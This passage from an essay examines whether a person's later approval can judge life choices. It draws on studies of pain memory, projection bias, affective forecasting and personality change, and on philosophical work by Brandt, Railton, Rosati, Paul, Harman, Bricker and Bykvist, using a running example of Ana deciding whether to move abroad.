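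Those patients had not been randomly assigned to long or short examinations, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) ran a randomised trial, *Memories of Colonoscopy*, with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but caused little pain. On average, these patients rated their pain in the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and the whole experience at 4.4, compared with 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years.

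The half-point difference is small, and both experiments concern short episodes of pain. Still, they show a weakness in later approval that is unrelated to preference change. The participants presumably disliked pain as much afterwards as before, yet many preferred the episode that contained more of it.

Their preference could reflect more than a faulty memory. Ariely and Loewenstein list many studies in which people prefer sequences that improve, including sequences of payments and holidays, and Rawls counts rising expectations as an advantage in a plan of life. A career that begins badly and ends well may really be better than the reverse, but it is harder to believe that a milder ending makes ninety seconds in cold water better than sixty. Ariely and Loewenstein also found that people pay more attention to duration when researchers ask for their judgements in other ways. We could therefore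 check a participant's preference by telling her, before she chooses, that the long trial was the short one with half a minute of milder pain added.

The longer colonoscopy is easier to defend, because a bad memory is unpleasant to live with and may lead a patient to avoid her next examination, which could leave a cancer undetected. In *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) asks whether doctors should add an interval of diminishing pain to improve the patient's memory of the procedure, and concludes that the findings create no serious ethical dilemma. A doctor can ask the patient about the trade-off beforehand, when her answer cannot depend on her memory of the procedure.

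Gladness and regret are themselves mixtures of feeling and judgement. White recalls Carla Bagnoli's example of Jackie, who finds careers in dance and architecture equally appealing and has equal talent for both. If Jackie dances, she may miss architecture without thinking that she chose wrongly. If we counted her pang as disapproval, we would condemn nearly every choice between two good things. (She can also stand by her decision while being sorry about how it turned out.)

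Feelings can still correct a person's judgement. White discusses Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who refuses to consider a relationship with the housekeeper because he thinks it improper for a butler. Years later she tells him that she has sometimes imagined a life with him, and he feels his heart break. The day before, he might well have said that he had lived as he should. His regret shows him that he cared about something he had not taken into account.

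### Giving the judge more information

Stevens might have chosen differently if he had known himself better, and many philosophers have wanted a judge without such gaps in knowledge. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered the view that a person's good is what she would now desire if she could foresee all the consequences of every course open to her and imagine them fully. On this view, Ana would make the judgement today, before living abroad has changed her. Rawls adopted a version of this idea but added that real people have limited information and should stop deliberating once the likely benefit of further thought no longer justifies the time and effort.

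Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy* in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, including facts about how she acquired her desires, and sees which desires survive. A man who craves wealth because he was poor as a child might find that the craving fades after he dwells on its origin. If it doesn't fade, Brandt counts it as rational.

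Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt's method is "inherently retrospective". The method tests and reforms desires a person already has, but does little to add the desires she will have later. If Ana fears living abroad because of one bad holiday, cognitive psychotherapy may cure her of the fear. It won't give her the attachments she would form over ten years in another country, which account for much of her later score of 9.

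Peter Railton treats the informed self as an adviser. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed version of him, considering what he would want in Lonnie's place, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Making the informed self an adviser improves on Sidgwick's formula because knowledge changes what a person needs. Someone who knows every street in a city would want his ignorant self to buy a map, even though he has no use for one himself.

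Lonnie and his adviser both want Lonnie to feel better. For Ana, we first have to decide whether to inform the Ana of today or the Ana who has emigrated. Even with all the facts, the first may still prefer home and the second may still prefer life abroad, because they differ in their values as well as in what they know.

### Can one adviser understand several lives?

An adviser with enough experience might overcome that difference by knowing what it is like to live each life, though David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that anyone could.

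In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considers how an adviser could learn what different lives are like. If somebody describes them to her, she will miss what people learn only by living them. If she lives them one after another, each will affect how she experiences the next. Sobel's example is an Amish person who knows nothing of the options outside her community. An adviser who remembered those options could not experience the Amish person's life as that person does. The adviser could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end, but then she would have to take in many conflicting outlooks at once, and we have no reason to expect a calm and reliable verdict. According to a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel thinks that our limits, which this adviser lacks, help to form our capacity to value things as we do.

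Rosati begins *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) with choices between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Either choice would make us different persons, and we would come to value some of what we had chosen. She argues that fully appreciating a life requires the personality of the person who lives it, and that no one can have every personality at once. A shy adviser will misjudge the pleasures of a sociable life, and an adviser with no character at all would have no basis for preferring anything.

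Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information might turn Ana into someone whose concerns she doesn't share now, and she could fairly ask why that person's wishes should guide her. A similar doubt applies to what a whole society would approve of under ideal conditions.

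Defenders of informed advisers have replied to both objections. Sarch (2011) argues that none of Rosati's five arguments shows that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. If he is right, Rosati loses one ground for rejecting the adviser's authority. But Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, observes that full-information theories are attractive largely because they link people's good to their own motivations. Without that link, it is less clear why we should consult an informed version of Ana rather than simply list the things that are good for people.

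Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, keeps the link to a person's current motives. Rosati objects that these theories identify a person with those motives and so cannot account for her wish to become somebody different. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motives. If Ana wants to be more adventurous, the adviser starts from that wish as well as from her love of home. This seems right for people who are already dissatisfied with themselves, but it helps less with someone like the reluctant father, whose ideal was to stay as he was.

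The objection about incompatible lives doesn't rule out a more modest adviser. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration but doesn't need to have lived as a monk. Even in larger choices, someone who has worked in both a hospital and a school can tell a friend a good deal about each. Such an adviser can correct particular errors and compare lives that aren't too different, while leaving some pairs unranked. This preserves much of the practical use of informed advice, but not the claim that every choice has one fully informed verdict that settles what would be best.

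### What speaks for each choice

Someone who judges a plan while it is under way is living through its hardships and may still be able to stop it. If the girl cries before every lesson, remembering the lessons fondly at fifty won't show that they were painless. But people in the middle of a hard task can also lose sight of why they began, like the diner with the second glass in front of him.

The end of a plan is a good time to judge it if the plan is short and has a clear purpose. The woman with the report knows on Monday what it took and what it achieved. For a career or a habit, whose drawbacks build up slowly, we should want judgements from several times, and if they disagree, we should look at what each one takes into account. Rawls's requirement that every self be able to affirm the plan suits people who care most about avoiding self-reproach, but it is less suitable for people who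 hope to change.

If the aim is to reduce pain, ratings made at the time are better evidence than memories, because memories reflect little of how long the pain lasted. To judge a life that includes sacrifice or achievement, we need to compare it carefully with the alternatives, because adding up its pleasant minutes would miss what the sacrifice was for. Feelings such as Stevens's can then show us what we left out of the comparison.

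Better information is worth having whenever a person may be mistaken about the facts, and she can get it without a perfect adviser. Ana can learn some of what she needs from emigrants who have returned. Imagining what she would want if she knew everything may help her think about her own good, but an employer can't excuse sending her abroad against her will by saying that she would have agreed if she had known everything.

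## Predicting what people will approve of later

Suppose Ana decides to go by the opinion she will hold in ten years, after comparing both lives carefully. She still has to predict that opinion today. Part of this is ordinary forecasting about rents, salaries and how often she would see her parents. Forecasting her own preferences is harder. After a move, she would score moving 9 and staying 2, but a real person in her position wouldn't have those numbers.

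### Projecting present tastes

According to folk wisdom, people who shop for food while hungry buy too much, as if they were going to stay hungry all week. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that this is an example of a general error they call projection bias. People usually foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much.

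In their model, the value a person gets from something depends on her state, which covers whatever affects her tastes, such as hunger, habit or addiction. When she predicts how she will value an option in a different state, she mixes the true answer with her present valuation:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × true future utility + a × present utility.

The number a measures the strength of the bias. When a is 0, a person predicts her future tastes perfectly, and when it is 1, she assumes that they will never change.

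Suppose Ana tries to predict how she will score the two options once she has moved. With a = 0.5, she predicts 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 for moving and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 for staying. The table shows what happens as the bias gets stronger.

| Strength of bias (a) | Predicted score for moving | Predicted score for staying | What she expects after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | To be glad |
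| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 | To be glad |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | To regret it |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | To regret it |

With a = 0.8, Ana expects to regret a move that she would be glad she made. Her prediction flips at a = 7/9 (about 0.78), where her later preference for moving and her present preference for staying cancel out.

The bias doesn't affect what Ana predicts about staying, because her scores won't change if she stays. If the bias is strong, she therefore expects to be glad if she stays and sorry if she moves. She concludes that only staying would earn her later approval, when she would actually approve of either choice. Her forecast mostly reflects what she wants now, though she believes she is following her future self.

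In these figures, a point is again worth the same to Ana before and after the move. If she now scored staying 8 and moving 2, a bias of just over 0.5 would be enough to mislead her.

Some of the clearest evidence for the bias comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), described by Loewenstein and colleagues. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Among workers who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when they ate, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who had just eaten and chose a snack for after lunch. If the workers had predicted their tastes perfectly, only their later hunger would have mattered. But 42 per cent of the hungry workers chose an unhealthy snack for after lunch, and only 56 per cent of the full ones chose one for the late afternoon. If we treat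 these percentages as utilities, which is a rough approximation, a is about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones.

An experiment with coffee mugs gives similar figures. People who had received a mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that the others would pay $3.93, and the others guessed that the owners would ask $4.39, although the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. Each group's guess was a little less than halfway from the right answer to its own price. A separate study found the same error when people predicted their own valuations. People who imagined owning a mug predicted a lower selling price than they asked for once they had it.

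With a bias of this size, Ana would correctly predict that she would be glad to have moved. But the office workers misjudged what they would want after lunch even though they had been hungry thousands of times. Ana has never lived abroad, so her bias could well be stronger than theirs.

The bias also makes Ana's choice depend on the day she decides. Loewenstein and colleagues consider a shopper whose liking for a product varies from day to day. She overvalues it when she likes it more than usual, and undervalues it when she likes it less. If she has many chances to buy it and can't easily return it, she will tend to buy on a day when she overvalues it, so shoppers like her will buy too much. Similarly, if an overseas post stays open for months and Ana can't get her old job back, one miserable week at home may be enough to make her take it. She could guard against this by making her forecast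 on several days and waiting if the answers vary.

### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an *affective forecast*. Many studies have found that people overestimate how much major events will affect their happiness. In one that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), but dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Another study followed people waiting for a kidney transplant. A year later, those who had received one rated their lives lower than they had predicted, and those still without one rated theirs higher. Assistant professors also expected getting or being denied tenure to affect them more than former assistant professors said it had.

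The gap between patients' and healthy people's answers widened when researchers made the scale more precise, which is evidence against the explanation that the two groups simply use the scale differently. Getting healthy people to think about how people adapt sometimes brought their predictions closer to patients' reports (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003), which suggests that they had underestimated adaptation.

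Psychologists disagree about how large these errors are. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the way researchers ask their questions inflates the errors. A participant asked to predict how she will feel in general after an election may instead predict how she will feel about the result. If researchers later ask only how she feels in general, her answer may reflect unrelated parts of her life. When participants predicted and later reported their feelings about the event itself, they were quite accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people also overestimate the impact of events in studies without this flaw. The same flaw could affect the dialysis figures if healthy people imagined how they would feel about the treatment and patients rated their lives as a whole.

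Even a large error about feelings may not affect a forecast of approval. The patients who rated their lives at 0.56 presumably still wished that their kidneys worked. Healthy people who predicted 0.39 overestimated how bad dialysis is but were right that they would prefer to avoid it. The error matters more when the options are close. If Ana expects to be lonely abroad for ten years but would be lonely for only one, correcting this mistake could change which life she expects to prefer.

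### How much people expect to change

Longer plans require predicting a person's values and character as well as her feelings. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) claimed that adults of all ages underestimate how much they will change. Its more than 19,000 participants were aged 18 to 68, and nearly all were recruited through the website of a French television programme. Some predicted what they would be like in ten years, and others recalled what they had been like ten years before. The researchers compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how 18-year-olds expected to change by 28 with how 28-year-olds remembered changing between 18 and 28.

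The younger group consistently predicted less change than the older group remembered. The regression coefficients for this difference were −0.14 for personality (n = 7,519), −0.46 for the importance of ten basic values (n = 2,717), and −0.19 for favourites such as music and food and the identity of a best friend (n = 7,130). In another experiment with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

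Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves when it needed data on actual change. People may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this for personality, using 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The two tests agreed at 0.52 (higher numbers mean less change). Among the study's own participants, present personality agreed with recalled personality at 0.51 and with predicted personality at 0.65. This suggests that the memories were fairly accurate and the predictions were not, but the Americans had answered a different questionnaire, and the study made no such comparison for values.

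Later research followed the same individuals over time. In a long-running American survey, people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, predicted their rating ten years ahead, and gave a new rating about nine years later. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) found that people's ratings changed by an average of 0.15 points more than they had predicted. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) pointed out that only 36 per cent of people had expected too little change, while 38 per cent had been accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much.

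These findings are compatible. More people expected too little change than too much, but those who expected too little were still a minority. The teams disagreed mainly about whether direction matters. Quoidbach and colleagues counted a rise of two points and a fall of two points as the same amount of change. Busseri and Harris also looked at direction, and found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, while those in their seventies expected too much decline. Someone who wants to predict later approval needs to know the direction. If Ana expects to grow fond of city life and comes to hate it, her forecast was wrong, even if she correctly predicted how much her feelings would change.

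In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (2017), Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky found that young adults often fail to predict changes for the worse. They followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, asking both groups about their personality and values. The second group also took a knowledge quiz. On average, participants underestimated the size of their future changes by 0.72 standard deviations. In the first group, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of about 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings dropped by about 12. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained about 13.

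Measurement error may account for part of the gap. A student who hasn't changed at all might rate her conscientiousness at 70 one year and 64 the next, and an analysis of the size of changes would count those six points as a change. Her prediction, made in the same sitting as her first rating, contains less of this random variation. In Molouki and colleagues' results, the usual pattern appeared on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire. People answered that questionnaire more consistently over two weeks than the five-item version, which did show the pattern. We would expect this if measurement error were inflating the estimates, and such error could also have contributed to the 0.15-point difference in life satisfaction.

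In the most recent large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change in people in general between the ages of 15 and 90. The researchers compared these ratings with surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans underestimated change in all five major personality traits, but mostly overestimated it in a group of characteristics that includes self-esteem and life satisfaction. Because the researchers compared how much each characteristic changes relative to the others, these results don't show that people expect too little change overall.

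Not everyone expects to change little, and those who do aren't always wrong. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* describes four studies in which British participants expected to change less than they remembered having changed, while Chinese participants expected to change about as much. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults expected their openness and extraversion to stay the same for ten years, which broadly matches the usual pattern at their age. Ana may well be underestimating how much her values would change abroad, but she can't tell from these studies how much to correct her forecast.

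### Experiences that people cannot imagine in advance

In the model of projection bias, Ana's forecast contains some information about her true later scores unless a is 1. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that before some experiences we have no such information. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you are one. The change would teach you something you could not learn any other way and alter what you care about. Paul thinks having a child can do the same.

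Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, restates Paul's argument about parenthood. It concerns a woman who may permissibly have a child or not, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. She can't know what it is like to be pregnant and raise a child until she does it, just as someone who has never seen colour can't know what it is like to see red.
2. If she doesn't know what an experience would be like, she can't know how valuable it would be for her.
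3. She therefore can't compare the value of becoming a parent with the value of remaining childless.
4. So she can't rationally decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like.

Harman rejects the first step. Before she became a mother, she had loved a sister seven years younger in a partly parental way. She had also watched a close friend raise a baby, and loved that baby too. When her own child arrived, the love felt much as she had imagined. Harman agrees that a woman can't know in advance whether her baby will sleep well or whether she will suffer from postnatal depression, but sees this as ordinary uncertainty about which of several experiences the woman will have. The woman may still have a good idea of what each would be like. If she has been depressed before, she already knows a lot about what postnatal depression would be like.

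Harman's experience counts against the claim that nobody can know what parenthood will be like. It doesn't show that most people can, and she acknowledges that some parents are astonished by their feelings. She also judged the accuracy of her expectations afterwards, when her memory of them may have shifted to match what happened.

### Asking people who have been through it

Harman's second objection is that a person can learn the value of an experience without being able to imagine it. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all say it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, they are all glad they opened it, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. Harman thinks you could then rationally open the box without knowing what the experience would be like. You could likewise rationally leave it shut if they had all described something horrible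 and seemed lastingly less happy.

Harman applies this to Cecile, who can't imagine the devotion or the exhaustion of parents. Cecile can ask parents and childless people what has been good and bad in their lives. A trusted adviser might also tell her that most people with her personality and circumstances have richer lives as parents. Some of what she hears may be incomplete, since people long avoided talking about postnatal depression and still say too little about how hard breastfeeding can be. Harman replies that poor information can make Cecile's decision worse without making it irrational, because its rationality depends on the evidence she has.

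Harman's point about testimony answers Paul if Paul's claim is that a woman can't decide rationally after thinking about parenthood and talking to friends. On a narrower reading, Paul claims only that a woman can't decide by imagining parenthood for herself. Harman recognises that her point doesn't refute this narrower claim, but she thinks the claim is less interesting.

Other people's reports can be a better guide than imagination even to experiences that are easy to picture. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short speed date with a man. Some saw his photograph and profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, and their errors were about half as large. But participants believed the photograph and profile would be more useful. The women came from the same student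 community and were predicting a few minutes' enjoyment, so the result is weaker evidence about Ana's ten years abroad. Still, she could look for emigrants who resemble her, especially ones who also preferred to stay at home before they left.

Harman accepts that witnesses can mislead. Each has lived only one life, a problem that also affects studies comparing people who took different paths. Parents' gladness may come from love for their children, as the teenage mother's would. A father may say that having a child made his life better when he means that he can't bear to wish his daughter away. Harman therefore advises asking people for their reasons. If a parent talks only about the child she would not otherwise have had, Cecile should discount that parent's verdict. If the parent can say what she gained, what she lost and what her life would probably have been like without children, her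 judgment deserves more trust.

Paul also cites studies in which parents are often less happy than people without children. Harman answers that the value of parenthood lies mainly in its meaning and compares it to Mill's higher pleasures. If Harman is right, Cecile can't learn what she needs to know from parents' reports of their daily moods. She has to rely on their judgments of what is worth having in a life, which are harder to check.

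Attachment is less of a problem if Ana only wants to predict whether she will be glad she moved. Suppose every emigrant she meets is glad because of the spouse or friends they found abroad. She can reasonably expect to form such attachments too, and to be glad for the same reason. But she will have learned very little about whether the work, the new language and the distance from her parents are a good exchange for the life she has now.

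## Comparing the approval each path would lead to

Suppose Ana has forecast correctly that she would be glad to have moved abroad. She still can't conclude that she should move, because she would also be glad to have stayed. A *self-endorsing option* is one that a person would prefer to its alternative after choosing it, and both of Ana's options are of this kind. If her employer shows her grateful letters from staff he has sent abroad, she learns about only one of her two paths. She also needs to hear from people who turned down the same post, since they may be just as pleased. (The philosopher Dana Howard asks people who decide for others to consider all the relevant futures in this way.)

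Bykvist (2006) discusses the reverse case in *Prudence for changing selves*. A woman considering marriage knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and prefer being married if she doesn't. Each choice is a *self-condemning option*, meaning one that a person would wish she had not chosen if she chose it. If a plan were good only when the person would later approve of it, neither marrying nor staying single would be good, yet she has to do one or the other.

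Later approval settles a choice on its own only when one option is self-endorsing and the other is self-condemning. The woman with the Monday report faced such a choice, because she would have been glad to have finished it and sorry to have watched the film. Ana and the woman considering marriage need some way to compare how they would feel on each path.

### Scoring each life by the person who leads it

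The philosopher Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, noticed an ambiguity in the idea that a prudent person satisfies her preferences better than she would have done by acting differently. "Her preferences" could mean the ones she actually ends up with. It could also mean whichever ones she would have had in the life under discussion. Let U_w(v) be the value that the person who leads life w gives to life v. The two readings then give different tests for whether w was the ideally prudent life:

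- Analysis 1: U_w(w) ≥ U_w(v) for every life v that was open to her.
- Analysis 2: U_w(w) ≥ U_v(v) for every life v that was open to her.

Analysis 1 tests whether Ana ranks her own life at least as high as the others. She passes whether she stays or moves. Analysis 2 compares the score she would give to staying if she stayed with the score she would give to moving if she moved. Staying scores 6 and moving scores 9, so moving is better under Analysis 2.

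Bricker rejects Analysis 1 with the example of a pill that turns a man into the willing slave of a wicked master. He has a life that he himself considers miserable, but the pill also gives him a "bias toward the actual", so he always prefers what happens to what could have happened. Suppose he scores his life as a slave −4 and the free life he gave up −9, but would have scored the free life 5 if he had led it. Taking the pill passes Analysis 1, because −4 is more than −9, but it was a bad choice by Analysis 2, because −4 is less than 5.

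Another of his examples is closer to Ana's choice. A would-be philosopher can take a teaching job in rural Wyoming or give up philosophy and drive a cab in New York. He can't stand country living now, and he would still dislike it as a cab driver. If he went to Wyoming, he would come to prefer rodeos to symphonies and would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a cab driver. If he drives the cab, he can look back and say he was right not to go. He was wrong according to Analysis 2, although he will never think so.

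Bykvist similarly concludes that what you prudentially ought to do depends on how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. Allan Gibbard's essay *Interpersonal Comparisons* (1986) is another forerunner, with its idea of the intrinsic reward of a life to the person who lives it.

Ana should therefore compare 6 with 9. She should ignore the 4 and the 2, which are her opinions of lives she isn't leading, and therefore the margins of two and seven points by which she would be glad of her choice. In her case the margins favour moving too. But suppose that after a different move she would score her new life 5 and her old one 0. She would be glad to have moved by five points, mostly because she would despise her old life, and glad to have stayed by only two. Yet she would rate her life 6 if she stayed and 5 if she moved.

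This seems right as an account of what is good for Ana, but people who never lived a certain life can still have useful things to say about it. The Ana who stays at home may notice that her friends abroad have stopped calling their parents, and the Ana of today should want to know that. On Bykvist's theory, this observation can help today's Ana predict how she would feel about living abroad, but the stay-at-home Ana's disapproval does not in itself count against going.

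### What the comparison assumes

Comparing 6 with 9 again assumes that a point is worth the same to Ana whether she stays or moves abroad. Bricker admits that his test needs this assumption. He replies that any theory that weighs a person's preferences at different times already has to compare utilities across those times, and that people can change as much within one life as between two possible lives. His reply should persuade somebody who already accepts comparisons across time, but it doesn't show how to compare utilities across either times or possible lives. If living abroad would make Ana score more generously, so that her 9 there corresponded to a 5 at home, Analysis 2 would favour staying.

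Lives of different lengths raise a further problem. Bricker gives the example of a man with an incurable illness who has always thought that an extra year of severe decline would be worthless to him. Suppose that throughout his life he gives the longer life a score of 100 and the shorter one 101. If we add up one score for each year, the longer life gets 51 × 100 = 5,100 and the shorter one 50 × 101 = 5,050, so the longer life wins although he always preferred the shorter one. Bricker therefore averages the scores over each life, which gives 100 for the longer life and 101 for the shorter one. His average covers all the preferences a person has from birth to death, including those from before the choice, which Ana's table leaves out.

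Analysis 2 also has a weakness. A man would pass its test if a stronger pill than Bricker's made him adore his life as a slave and score it 9. Bricker's example doesn't reveal this because the man who takes the pill is miserable and gives his life a low score.

### A better life that she would regret

Bykvist's theory can also guide the woman who would regret either choice. Suppose she would feel as follows.

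| If she | Score for being married | Score for being single | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marries | 5 | 9 | 4 points |
| Stays single | 4 | 3 | 1 point |

She should stay single if the aim is to keep her regret small. But she would then score her own life 3, when she could have married and scored it 5. On Bykvist's theory she should marry, even though she would then have four points of regret about not staying single. The single life would not have been as good as she imagines, because she would have scored it 3 if she had led it.

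Bykvist returned to the case in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (2010), where he argued that it threatens to make desire-satisfaction theories of well-being inconsistent if they also hold that a person must prefer whatever is better for her. The problem arises if which life is better for her doesn't depend on which one she leads. If marriage is better, she should prefer it when married, but then she prefers single life. If single life is better, she should prefer it when single, but then she prefers marriage. If the two are equally good, she should be indifferent, but she never is. Ana's case raises the same problem, because she would prefer whichever life she wasn't leading.

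Bykvist gives up the requirement that a person prefer what is better for her. A life can be better for her even if she would not rank it higher while leading it. This keeps well-being dependent on her attitudes, but it makes the theory somewhat less appealing, because it implies that the married woman's life is better for her than the one she would rather have. It seems odd to tell someone this, which is part of why people find it plausible that preferences determine well-being.

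His more recent work considers attitudes that change within a single life. In an example from Thomas Nagel, someone favours adventure over quiet in his youth and has a different attitude in old age. Moreno (2025) objects to Bykvist's solution because she thinks well-being at a time is not a single concept, and that we should split the question into several. If she is right, even the question "how good is Ana's life abroad in its tenth year?" may have more than one answer.

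### Levitt's coin tosses

Researchers can compare similar people who took different paths, since nobody can take both and report on each. The economist Steven Levitt did this in *Heads or Tails* (2021). On a website linked to his Freakonomics books, he invited people who were undecided about a change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, to toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change, and tails meant not making it. Visitors tossed more than 20,000 coins, and Levitt surveyed participants two months and six months later. As a check, he also sent questions to friends or relatives they had named.

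The coin toss avoids a problem Ana faces when she talks to emigrants. People who emigrate differ from people who stay, so if emigrants are happier, they may have been happier to begin with. In Levitt's experiment, chance decided who got heads. Not everyone followed the coin, so he had to scale up the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups. For example, if heads led an extra quarter of participants to make a change, and the heads group ended up half a point happier on average, then the change raised happiness by 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 points among people who made it because of the coin. Levitt's actual estimate for important decisions was about two points on a ten-point scale after six months. Participants who got heads were also more satisfied with their decisions and more likely to say they would decide the same way again.

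The happiness ratings come close to the comparison that Bykvist recommends, because each participant rated only the life she was leading. The match isn't exact, since happiness is only part of how a person feels about her life. Participants' answers about whether they would decide the same way again resemble the margins in Ana's table, because to answer, they had to compare the chosen life with the alternative.

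Two points is a very large effect, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The participants had sought out the website, and many never answered the later surveys. Someone who quit her job on the coin's advice and loved the result may have been keener to report back than someone who regretted it. Six months is also too short to show how a divorce or a new career turns out. And the estimate applies to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, which excludes Ana because she clearly prefers to stay.

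### The Turnaway Study

Diana Greene Foster and her colleagues in the Turnaway Study followed women for five years after they had sought an abortion at one of 30 facilities in the United States. Some had the abortion shortly before the facility's time limit, and the facility turned away others who had just passed it. These two groups are more alike than most groups of people who took different paths, although the women were not assigned at random. A third group had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. The study is useful here only as evidence about how people judge an outcome afterwards.

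*Emotions and Decision Rightness over Five Years Following an Abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 667 women who had obtained an abortion. According to its statistical model, 97.5 per cent thought a week afterwards that the decision had been right for them, and 99 per cent thought so after five years. Among women whom facilities had turned away, 65 per cent still wished a week later that they could have had the abortion, according to Foster's book *The Turnaway Study* (2020). That figure fell to 12 per cent after the birth and 4 per cent after five years.

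Most women in each group, then, did not end up wishing for the other outcome. The percentages can't show which outcome was better for them, because Bykvist's comparison depends on how well each woman thought her life was going, not on how many women accepted their outcome. The researchers also asked the two groups different questions. A woman who no longer wishes she had had an abortion may still think the facility should not have refused her, and she may be thinking of a child she loves, as the mother in Harman's example does.

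Only about 38 per cent of the eligible women agreed to take part, and about 58 per cent of the 956 who completed the first interview were still taking part after five years. If women who regretted the outcome were more likely to refuse or drop out, the figures understate how common regret was. Some women may also have been unwilling to tell an interviewer that they wished for a different outcome, especially once they were raising a child. The fall from 65 to 12 per cent is still large, and most of it happened within months. Asked for their considered view, these women would have given a very different answer a week after the refusal than after the birth.

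### Moves that lead back to the start

In the examples so far, each person has had one choice to make. People also change their lives in steps, and a new difficulty arises even if they approve of every step before and after taking it. Suppose Ben can live in any of three towns, and his ranking of them depends on where he lives.

| Where Ben lives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
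| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Ben starts in A and moves to B, which he prefers. Once there, he still prefers B to A, so he is glad he moved. He now prefers C to B, so he moves again and is glad of that too. In C, he prefers A to C, so he moves back. Once in A, he still prefers it to C and doesn't regret leaving. He has paid for three moves and is back where he started.

The woman considering marriage could also go in a circle, by marrying, divorcing and marrying again. But she would regret each step as soon as she had taken it, and she might take the regret as a warning to stop. Ben gets no such warning, because he would approve of each move if he compared his new town with the one he had just left.

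Scores of the kind Bykvist uses can't form a cycle. Suppose Ben scores each town while living in it, and gives A a 6, B a 7 and C a 5. B is the best town for him, so moving from B to C makes his life worse by two points, even though he approves of the move both before and after it. He may, for instance, give C a 9 while he is still in B, then give C a 5 and B only a 1 after moving. His later approval is sincere, but he approves because he now likes B less, and C is worse than he expected.

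### When improvements cannot circle

Ben's case matters to economists because they usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and the economy may also shape those preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He argues that the rod is still useful if we know how its length changes, and looks for a pattern of preference change under which a series of improvements never leads back to the start.

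His pattern is that people come to favour whatever they have. He calls such preferences "adaptive", but Jon Elster gave that word a different meaning, so *status-quo-favouring preferences* is a clearer name. The options are baskets of goods. If a person goes on having basket x, her preferences settle down, and von Weizsäcker calls the preferences they settle into the ones *induced* by x. His main definitions are as follows:

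1. Preferences are status-quo-favouring if, for any two baskets x and y, a person who prefers y to x with the preferences induced by x also prefers y to x with the preferences induced by y. The same must hold when "finds y at least as good as x" replaces "prefers y to x".
2. An *improving sequence* is a finite series of baskets in which she prefers each basket to the one before it, with the preferences induced by the one before it.
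3. An improving sequence is an *improvement path* if every later basket differs from the first. If all improving sequences are improvement paths, they are non-circular.

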